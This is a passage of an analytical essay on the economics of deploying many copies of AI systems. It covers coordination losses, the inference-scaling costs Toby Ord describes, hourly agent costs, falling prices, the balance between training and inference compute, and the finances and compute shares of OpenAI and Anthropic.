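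The commenter had not published his data, and others in the discussion thought instead that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments on it were fairly simple and led to a Nobel Prize, but within a few years a publishable result required several layers in an arrangement that was extremely difficult to make. The graphene researcher also doubted that science would keep its current pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, as the commenter's argument seems to imply. If the limit is attention, better ways of sharing results could remove it, and copies might read far more than people do. If the remaining problems are harder, each extra copy would add less than the one before, even if the copies combined their work perfectly.

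At Karnofsky's scale, small differences in how well copies combine have a large effect on what they achieve together. Suppose that N copies working together achieve as much as N^k copies would if they combined perfectly. If k is 1, 300 million copies count as the full 300 million. If k is 0.8, they count as about 6 million, and if it is 0.5, as only about 17,000. These values are illustrative, and k would probably vary with the kind of work. It should be close to 1 for translating separate documents and much lower for writing a program whose parts all depend on one another.

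To test this view, researchers would have to give the same total inference compute to one copy that works for a long time, to many copies that work separately, and to many copies that cooperate. If the cooperating copies finish projects that the others fail, even when a verifier picks the best separate attempt, cooperation has made new tasks possible. It has only added speed if they finish the same projects sooner. The total should include the computation that copies use to send messages and to repair parts that don't fit together.

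Pooled learning needs a separate test. Researchers could let one group of copies share notes over many tasks while a second group works without shared notes, then give both groups problems that no single copy has had enough experience to solve. Both tests would have to cover a wide range of group sizes, because k may fall as groups grow and researchers could not tell from ten copies what happens with ten million.

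## The case that running costs keep copies few at first

Karnofsky's 300 million copies are possible only if each one is cheap to run. Toby Ord questioned that assumption in an essay that Forethought published in February 2025. Employees at leading AI companies had recently told reporters that training models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains. OpenAI had also shown that its new reasoning model, o1, scored higher on a difficult mathematics test when it used more computation on each problem, which researchers call inference scaling. Ord asked what would follow if most further progress came from inference scaling.

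### Why more inference means fewer copies

Unlike training compute, inference compute is needed again for every task. If a new model needs 100 times more inference compute per task, chips that could have handled a million tasks at a time can handle only 10,000. Ord argues that when the model is first ready, its developer can use it for only 1% as many tasks as if the same ability had come from more training. In GATE's formula for digital workers, N = C / R, the chips (C) are the same but R has grown a hundredfold.

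Ord adds in a footnote that one could also think of the copies as slower rather than fewer. If the extra computation goes into a longer chain of reasoning, each copy writes at its usual speed but takes 100 times as long to finish. A copy that worked at 50 times human speed, which is within Amodei's range, would then work at half human speed. Either way, the chips do a hundredth as much work in a day.

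The 1% figure is probably a little low, because more training usually also increases the computation needed to run a model. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times more inference improves a model about as much as five times more pre-training (the main phase of training), so a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 25 times more pre-training. His appendix assumes that developers split extra training compute evenly between more weights and more text, so a model with 25 times the training would have about five times as many weights and need about five times as much computation per token. On the same chips, the developer could run a fifth as many copies of the better-trained model as of the original, but only a hundredth as many of the model that relies on inference. The difference between the two routes is then a factor of 20, which is still large.

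The reduction does not apply to every task. Ord expects inference scaling to help most where people can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and where the task would take a person a long time. A developer can spend 1,000 times the usual amount on a hard proof and the usual amount on a simple question. His appendix gives an approximate formula for all the computation a model uses over its lifetime:

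C ≈ ND + P + dNI

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training text, P the computation spent on later phases of training, d the number of tasks and I the number of tokens per task. For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord uses rough values of 10^12 for N, 10^13 for D and 1,000 for I. With these values, the model must do 10 billion tasks before running it has used more computation than pre-training. If each task took 100,000 tokens, the figure would be 100 million tasks. But someone who wanted the answer to a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the computation became noticeable next to that used in training. High inference costs are therefore a much greater obstacle to mass use than to a few important uses.

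Running costs also make stolen weights less useful. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every task, and Ord expects those payments to be most of the total cost at the scale of today's leading services.

### When a copy costs more than a person

Ord thinks the first human-level AI systems might cost more than human workers for a time, because each tenfold increase in inference can make a system up to ten times more expensive to run. Trends before inference scaling suggested that the first system able to do a person's job would cost much less than the person's wage. Its profits could then have paid for more copies, the loop Karnofsky described.

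During that time, few employers would have a reason to replace anyone, and the loop could not start from ordinary jobs. Ord sees an opportunity for researchers to study the systems for safety, and show them to political leaders, before the systems transformed society. In GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, another version of the essay, he is more cautious about some of his other conclusions but keeps the claim that inference scaling would reduce the impact of the first human-level models.

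Ord acknowledges that "human-level" is a loose term, since AI is already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. He suggests asking, for each job, whether the first system to do it better than a person costs more or less than the person's wage. Even if the system costs more, a company might use it to fix an urgent fault at night or to do the work of a specialist it cannot hire.

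### Moving the cost into training

Ord's argument applies when developers spend the extra inference compute on users' tasks. They could instead spend it during training, as his essay describes Google's DeepMind doing with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program combined a neural network, which suggested moves without looking ahead, with a search that looked ahead by running the network thousands of times. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, then ran the search with the improved network, and repeated the process.

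The finished program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with the search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without the search it was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a professional. Training had let it play at that level with little computation, but its strongest play still needed the search, which took much more. Ord was unsure whether the same method would work for language models. If it does, copies with last year's abilities could become plentiful while the newest abilities still take a lot of inference.

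Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Ord has since argued that this mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so users still pay for the gains on every task. He compared two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Using 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

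Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts have no numbers on their horizontal axes, because OpenAI removed them, and they contain few data points. Training methods also matter. In a separate comparison at a much smaller scale, one method improved more than twice as fast as another with extra computation. But Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning.

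Reasoning already accounts for most of the cost of running these models. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compared models on several benchmarks and found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost when reasoning was switched on. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the share rose from 76.7% at the second-highest effort setting to 85.5% at the highest. Higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy.

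### What AI agents cost per hour

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord looked for evidence in data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person.

Ord asked how much AI agents cost per hour of human work. If a task takes an engineer two hours and the AI uses $20 of computation on it, the AI costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes. If time horizons triple each year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, AI stays equally competitive with people. If the cost grows faster, the best agents become less competitive each year even as they take on longer tasks. Ord compares them to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but aren't practical for everyday driving.

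Ord asked METR for its spending on each model, but the totals would have been misleading. To find the best a model can do, METR keeps spending until performance stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. Ord instead used a chart published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the length of task each model can handle against the money spent on the task. The line for people is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Each AI model's line eventually flattens, after which spending more adds almost nothing to the length of task the model can handle.

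If a model needs c dollars to handle tasks of length h, its hourly cost is c / h. This cost is lowest at what Ord calls the "sweet spot", where spending 1% more lets the model handle tasks 1% longer. The hourly cost rises beyond that point. Ord places the start of the plateau where handling tasks 1% longer takes 10% more money, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | At a lower-cost point | Near the limit of its ability |
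|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 an hour at its sweet spot | $350 an hour on 1.5-hour tasks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot | $13 an hour at the start of its plateau |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot | – |
| Human software engineer | $120 an hour | – |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. For a 1.5-hour task, an engineer costs $180, while each attempt by o3 costs $525 and fails half the time. If failures are easy to spot and each new attempt has the same chance of success, o3 costs $1,050 on average per completed task.

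The hourly cost determines how many copies a budget can support. With $1 million, a company could buy 2.5 million hours of human-equivalent work from Grok 4 at its sweet spot, but only about 77,000 hours near its limit. The same money would buy 25,000 hours from o3 at its sweet spot and about 2,900 near its limit, compared with 8,300 hours from engineers. A company could therefore run far more copies of a model on easy tasks than on tasks the model can barely do.

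Ord also found that models that could handle longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots. He describes the correlation as weak but clear, and takes it as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He did not plot the costs against release dates or calculate a trend line, and the chart covers only a few models.

Ord was also puzzled by how expensive the OpenAI models looked. METR's prices for them seem to have been estimates based on o1, and he suspects the true costs could be several times lower. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. These doubts about the prices weaken his claim that some agents already cost about as much as people, because both of his examples, o3 and GPT-5, are OpenAI models. The highest figure he gives for any other company's model is $13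 an hour for Grok 4, about a ninth of the engineer's rate.

### Comparing the AI's bill with the person's

In a footnote to its reply, Epoch AI relays a point from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that even an expensive new ability should be judged by how its cost compares with the cost of having people do the same task. This comparison can be expressed as the ratio of the AI's cost to a person's cost on tasks at the edge of what the model can do. If the next model costs five times as much per task, but those tasks would also take a person five times as long, the ratio stays the same. To show that AI is becoming less competitive, one would need to find that the ratio rises from one model to the next, with each model measured at its own time horizon.

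In Ord's figures, the ratio of a model's cost to an engineer's does not rise steadily. It is 2.9 for o3 on 1.5-hour tasks, 1.0 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and about 0.1 for Grok 4. GPT-5, the newer of the two OpenAI models, could therefore handle longer tasks at a lower relative cost. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a longer time horizon need not come with a higher ratio.

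For tasks well within a model's range, running the model can cost far less than paying a person. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares people and agents on tasks from several occupations. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures include tasks where the agent's work wasn't good enough to use, so they overstate what an employer would have saved.

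Among models available at the same time, a slightly better result can cost far more. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), researchers gave agents long AI research and development tasks in June and July 2026 and recorded each model's best score in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average of $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. A user who accepted the slightly lower score could run more than five copies of GPT-5.5 for the price of one copy of Opus. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) uses list prices from October 2026 and reports that a data-analysis task costs $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and at most $0.055 with the Chinese model GLM, so Astra costs more than 150 times as much.

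### How fast the price falls

Epoch AI's main objection is that Ord's analysis includes only models that were among the best when they came out, so it shows what an ability costs when it is new but not how quickly that price falls. Prices fall because developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and find ways to produce each token with less computation. The chips needed for a given amount of calculation also get cheaper.

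Epoch AI illustrates the fall in running costs with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months, or roughly five times a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by 5 to 10 times a year. At the fast end, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. At the slow end, it would still cost $2,000 after two years.

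Epoch AI doubts that the trend can continue indefinitely, because very small models may never make good general-purpose agents. Small models trained to imitate large ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the cost of useful work may be falling more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated both the price of a fixed ability and the price of the best available one. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Looking only at models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, they estimated how fast the price of a given score fell:

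- On GPQA Diamond it fell 5.3 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5).
- On problems in the style of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell 11.7 times a year (5.3 to 25.9).
- On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, it fell 4.7 times a year (0.7 to 32.2).

The software estimate is based on only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. This is a serious gap because the work people want from agents is more like software tasks than exam questions.

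Over the same period, the cost of running the model with the highest score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues explain that this can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. The rate of increase is very uncertain because the paper's samples contain only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks.

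A later Epoch AI report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman's *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), estimates that prices have fallen faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023, averaged over five benchmarks. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, o3 answered about 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average of $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it at $0.0004 per question. Emberson and Roodman found that prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until competitors catch up, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, part of the high price at release is profit rather than the result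 of a chip shortage.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He built a price index from 21,024 listed prices and used benchmark scores to compare models of equal ability. The price per token for a given ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The index did not fall between January and July 2026. New models tend to cost about as much per token as the models they surpass, so buyers mostly get a better model at the old price.

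Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Emberson and Roodman follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. The index also measures the price per token, so it doesn't capture savings from models that need fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, the price per token nearly tripled while the cost of the work fell by two thirds.

Zhu estimated prices per completed task but could not tell whether they had fallen or risen. His token counts came from a single set of measurements in mid-2026, which he applied to all earlier months, and his data covered only 14 of the 87 models that mark the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data. He acknowledges that he could not test their result. The cheapest adequate model is a better guide than Zhu's index to the number of copies a developer could run, but the index is closer to what customers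 experience if they rarely switch models.

### Release day and a year later

Prices can fall for reasons that don't reduce the computation each copy needs, such as competition. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at models with published weights, whose prices include less profit because many companies can host them. After they removed the effect of cheaper chips, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about three each year. This rate is a better guide than the full price decline to how many more copies the same chips could run each year at the same level of ability.

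At that rate, it would take a little over four years to offset a hundredfold increase in inference. Prices falling tenfold a year would offset it for a buyer in two years, so the number of copies on a fixed set of chips could stay low for longer than prices suggest. Developers also keep adding chips, and Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year.

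If the first system able to do a job costs more than a worker, the difference may not last long. Ord's highest figure is $350 an hour for o3, compared with $120 for the engineer. If the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the AI becomes cheaper than the engineer within six to eight months. If it falls by a factor of three each year, this takes about a year.

Ord's argument is therefore strongest for the day a model is released. If a new model needs heavy inference to do its best work, few copies will do that work at first. The first system to do a particular job may also cost more than a person, though Ord hasn't shown that most such systems will. The evidence for a lasting shortage of copies with any given ability is much weaker, because a cheaper model can usually do the same work a year later. The newest abilities may still be expensive every year, because each record-setting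 model relies on more inference than the last.

A company that needs the best model would then have relatively few copies of it, while companies that need only last year's abilities could run many more. The rapid growth in copies that Karnofsky describes could still happen, but it would start perhaps months or a few years later. The delay could be shorter if the developer used its first, expensive copies to find cheaper ways of running the model, since it might be willing to pay more than an engineer's wage for that work.

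## How training cost shapes the number and quality of copies

A developer has to recover what it spent on training as well as what it pays to run each copy. Training is a fixed cost, so the amount each copy must earn depends on how many copies there are and how long they work before a better model replaces them.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. If it does the work of 1,000 digital workers for one 2,000-hour working year, the training cost is spread over 2 million hours, or $500 an hour. That is more than four times the $120 an hour Ord used for a software engineer, and it excludes the cost of running the model. With 7 million digital workers, the training cost is spread over 14 billion hours, or about 7 cents an hour.

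An hour of a digital worker's time costs F / (N × h) + r, where F is the training cost, N the number of digital workers, h the hours each one works before the model is out of date, and r the cost of running one for an hour. A short product life reduces h and so raises the hourly cost. GPT-5 and its minor update were OpenAI's leading models for only about four months. The developer of a model with the same lifespan would have a third of a year's hours to recover the training cost.

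| Digital workers | Training cost per hour, one-year life | Training cost per hour, four-month life |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| 7 million | 7 cents | 21 cents |

With only 1,000 workers, almost no ordinary job would pay enough to cover training. With 7 million, the running cost matters far more than training, which adds only 14 cents even if the product life is very short. Once the developer has paid for training, every copy that earns more than its running cost helps to recover the money. This fits Karnofsky's expectation that investors who had paid for training would pay for copies too.

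The number of copies also affects how good each copy can be. If the developer in the example spends a second billion dollars on training, the cost of each hour of work rises by $500 in the small deployment and 7 cents in the large one. If the extra training saves a dollar an hour in running costs, it easily pays for itself in the large deployment but loses money in the small one. A company that expects to run millions of copies can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person.

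### Why doubling the chips can more than double the output

In Epoch AI's essay on the "train-once-deploy-many" property, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu work out how large this advantage could be. They write f(T, I) for the output of an AI system, where T is the compute used to train it and I is the total compute used to run it. Output could be, for example, the number of lines of code of a certain quality. They make two assumptions.

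The first is that twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much. If g(T) is the output that a model trained with T produces per unit of inference compute, then

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

The second is that inference compute can replace training compute. If the developer divides training compute by some factor x, it can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x^c:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

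The constant c measures how much inference compute it takes to make up for less training. A model with a tenth of the training needs ten times the inference compute to produce the same output if c is 1, and about 3.2 times if c is 0.5.

The second equation holds for any x, so x can equal T. The training compute on the right-hand side then becomes T/T, or 1:

f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c)

By the first assumption, the right-hand side equals g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a fixed number, output is proportional to I × T^c.

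A developer that doubles its chips can double both T and I. Output then rises by a factor of 2 × 2^c. The 2 comes from running twice as many copies, and the 2^c comes from each copy getting more done with the same computation. Output rises fourfold if c = 1 and about 2.8-fold if c = 0.5. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, because doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate the case of c = 1 with a model that uses 10^26 FLOP for training and another 10^26 for inference. Adding 10^26 FLOP to either training or inference doubles output. Adding that much to both doubles total compute and quadruples output.

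Under the same formula, a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the most output by putting a share of c / (1 + c) into training, which is half the compute if c is 1 and a third if c is 0.5. Putting nearly all of it into training would produce an excellent model but leave enough compute for only a few copies, while using nearly all of it to run copies would produce many poor ones.

### How developers trade training for inference

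Epoch AI lists five techniques that shift computation between training and running a model while keeping performance about the same.

| Technique | How it works | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Train a smaller model on more text than would give the best result for the training budget | More | Less |
| Distillation | Train a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one | More | Less |
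| Tree search | Explore possible sequences of decisions while the model runs | Less | More |
| Repeated sampling | Produce many answers and use a verifier to pick one | Less | More |
| Chain of thought | Have the model reason in explicit steps before it answers | Less | More |

Overtraining reduces running costs because the computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, at least when the context is short. A developer that expects heavy use can spend more on training to get a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one.

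In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated that, as a rule of thumb, each of these techniques can save about a factor of ten in training or inference compute, though the savings vary widely between techniques and tasks. They found that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute, which puts c between 1 and 2. GATE uses the same range for its parameter m, which plays the same role as c.

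Their estimate predates today's reasoning models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* has a newer comparison on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models in one band of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. If every token cost the same, c would be about 1.2.

But tokens from a smaller model take less computation to generate. If, as Ord assumes, extra training computation is split evenly between more weights and more text, the model with a tenth of the training would have about a third as many weights. Generating 14 times as many tokens with it would then take only about 4.5 times as much computation, so c would be about 0.66. Doubling the chips would still roughly triple output. One benchmark isn't enough to establish the value of c, but a value below 1 is plausible.

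### Where the formula stops working

Developers can trade training compute for inference compute only over a limited range. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that their result still holds if the trade-off works only within a certain range of ratios between the two, because a developer that doubles both keeps the ratio the same.

Even within that range, increasing returns must end at some point. If they continued forever, a large enough set of chips would produce each token with less than one arithmetic operation, which is impossible. Presumably, any product requires some minimum computation per unit, and beyond some level of training the model gets no better at making it. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect increasing returns to last for some number of doublings, but don't say how many.

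They also assume that prices stay the same. If c is 1, a translation company that doubles its chips can produce four times as many translations. But if it has to halve its price to sell them all, its revenue only doubles, so it no longer gets increasing returns on its chips. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption also applies here, because an organisation that can't yet use more AI work won't pay for it.

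The assumption that matters most for copies is the first, that output grows in proportion to their number. Erdil and Besiroglu assume this and offer no evidence for it beyond the intuition that two copies do twice as much as one. This is reasonable for separate jobs, but on a joint project N copies may achieve only as much as N^k copies that combine perfectly. If the trade-off between training and inference is unchanged, output is then proportional to (I × T^c)^k. Doubling the chips multiplies it by 2^(k(1 + c)):

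| | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (no losses) | 4 | 2.8 |
| k = 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| k = 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 |

If k is 0.5, returns are no longer increasing even when c is 1, and when c is 0.5, doubling the chips less than doubles the output. Whether copies produce increasing returns on a joint project therefore depends on k.

The essay's most dramatic conclusion, that growth would keep accelerating, also relies on output rising in proportion to the number of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu imagine an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use every new chip to train or run more AI. Each time the stock of chips doubles, training compute eventually doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c. They acknowledge that several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, including proportional output and chips that never wear out.

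### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent less, but its compute and infrastructure bill is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's bill rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

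The most detailed figures come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the prospectus to estimate how the company divided its compute. The estimates for OpenAI come from several Epoch AI analyses of press reports.

| | Research and training | Serving users, including free use | Share for serving |
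|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | about $8.8 billion | about 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | at most $1.1 billion | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at most 34% |

The OpenAI figures for 2025 combine separate estimates. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that the share for serving was closer to 40%. Close to half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went on users who didn't pay.

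Neither company uses most of its research compute to train the models it releases. Of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training text and other research. A formula with only T and I leaves out this other spending, which teaches developers how to train models and also helps with later ones. The shares in the table therefore can't show whether a developer has found the best balance between T and I.

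Some of the research spending also pays for running copies. Anthropic's estimate for research and training includes its own staff's use of Claude, so the share for serving users understates how much of its compute goes to inference.

Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had available. It could presumably have sold more of Claude's work, yet the share of compute it used for serving customers fell between the two periods. The company doesn't disclose how it decides to divide its compute, but the figures suggest that it valued better future models above more copies for current customers. The share may also have fallen because Anthropic served its models more efficiently, which freed chips for research.

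Contracts also fix part of the running cost. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays as the chips become available, whether or not customers use them. While some of those chips are idle, running another copy costs it little extra. When demand exceeds capacity, it has to find more capacity at short notice. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute, about half the total, under short-term agreements that cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

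### Whether a model earns back its cost

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that each model earns enough to pay for its own development, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. Sevilla and colleagues tested this claim on GPT-5. Because OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, they estimated the revenue and costs of everything the company sold between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and GPT-5.2's release in December.

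They estimate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue over those four months and spent about $4 billion on inference. This left a gross profit of $2 billion, a margin of about 30% (90% confidence interval 25% to 45%). Most of that went to staff, marketing and administration, so OpenAI roughly broke even before research and development. It then owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under their agreement.

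Running the models therefore brought in more money than the computation cost, but not enough to pay for developing them. In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development, two and a half times the gross profit it then made. At the same rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn that back. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months.

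The $5 billion is an arbitrary measure of what GPT-5 cost, because it leaves out earlier research on reasoning models that GPT-5 drew on and includes work that will help its successors. A model that loses money can also attract customers and investors for the next one. Still, we would expect this result from the fixed-cost formula when h is small, and OpenAI's many users didn't make up for GPT-5's short life.

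The gap widened at OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, when it spent $8.6 billion on research and development and made a gross profit of $2.2 billion, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*. Much of that research was for unreleased models, so these figures aren't quite comparable with those for GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't seem to expect sales to cover its costs soon. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes a presentation in which OpenAI projects $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030 and $856 billion in spending on compute and infrastructure alone.

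Anthropic did much better in the same year. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. After that cost, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. Operating profit is what remains after all the costs of running the business, including research, so revenue from customers that quarter covered both the current models and work on the next ones.

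Anthropic's profitable quarter shows that a company can make money from models with short product lives if customers want enough of their work in that time. But one such quarter doesn't show that each model will pay for itself. Anthropic still made an operating loss over the half-year, and compute costs then rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. Its high margin is also partly due to scarcity, because a company with more customers than it can serve has little need to cut prices.

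### Few developers or many

High fixed costs favour large developers. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion training equally good models, and one sells the work of 7 million digital workers while the other sells the work of 700,000. To recover its training cost, the first has to charge 7 cents per hour of work and the second has to charge 71 cents. The larger company can undercut its rival, or it can spend ten times as much on training for the same hourly charge and offer a better model. If doubling the chips more than doubles output, the larger company's lead grows further.

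The market shows some signs of this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In what it calls a naïve illustration, two companies that together start with 20% and grow a third faster than the rest of the industry would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A newcomer would struggle to match Anthropic's contracts for future chips, which Tom's Hardware puts at roughly $800 billion in total.

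Catching up with a leading AI developer costs much less than getting there first. If final training runs account for only about a tenth of research compute, a competitor can skip most of the experiments once it has learned which methods work. On the 2024 figures, it might then spend something like $500 million to repeat what cost OpenAI $5 billion. Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a leading model's answers, can also reduce the cost.

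A company that downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, has an F of zero and pays only to run its copies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model had the cyber abilities that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. Some open models are small enough to run on a personal computer, and in 2025 Epoch AI found that even these trailed the leading models by less than a year. Epoch AI concluded that a company can't easily keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability.

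This competition already affects prices. 张 reports that in late July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and that of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, as open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek were catching up and business customers were becoming careful about spending.

Someone still has to pay the fixed cost of training an open-weight model, and a developer that gives its weights away has fewer ways to recover the money. Open weights also do little to help a newcomer catch up with the leading developers. By the time an open model matches a leading one, the leader has usually released a better model and can charge more for it. Imitation shortens the time in which a developer can profit from each model, so staying ahead means paying for research repeatedly, which only a few companies can afford.

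## How many copies today's chips can run, and how fast

A developer can run only as many copies of a trained system as its chips allow. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer. The estimate is very rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It counts labour only on tasks that AI can already do, which still excludes a lot of work. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, describes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from the institute's own work and none met its standard for an employee.

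### From tokens to digital workers

The calculation has the same form as GATE's N = C / R, but with C and R measured in tokens. C is the number of tokens GPT-5 produced each day, and R is the number equivalent to one person's working day.

Epoch AI worked out C in two ways. It estimated from press reports that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, and used 44% of it to run models. Chips that run a language model reach only a fraction of their peak speed, which Epoch AI put at 5% to 30%. That left about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, but Epoch AI guessed that the model uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token. Each weight takes two operations, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion. Dividing 10^25 by that range gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

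The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at the previous year's rate of growth this would have reached 4 billion by September. If an average message takes 4,000 tokens, ChatGPT produced 16 trillion tokens a day, and Epoch AI added a quarter for the API to get 20 trillion. The two estimates agree, but the message length is an assumption, and doubling it would double the second estimate. Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

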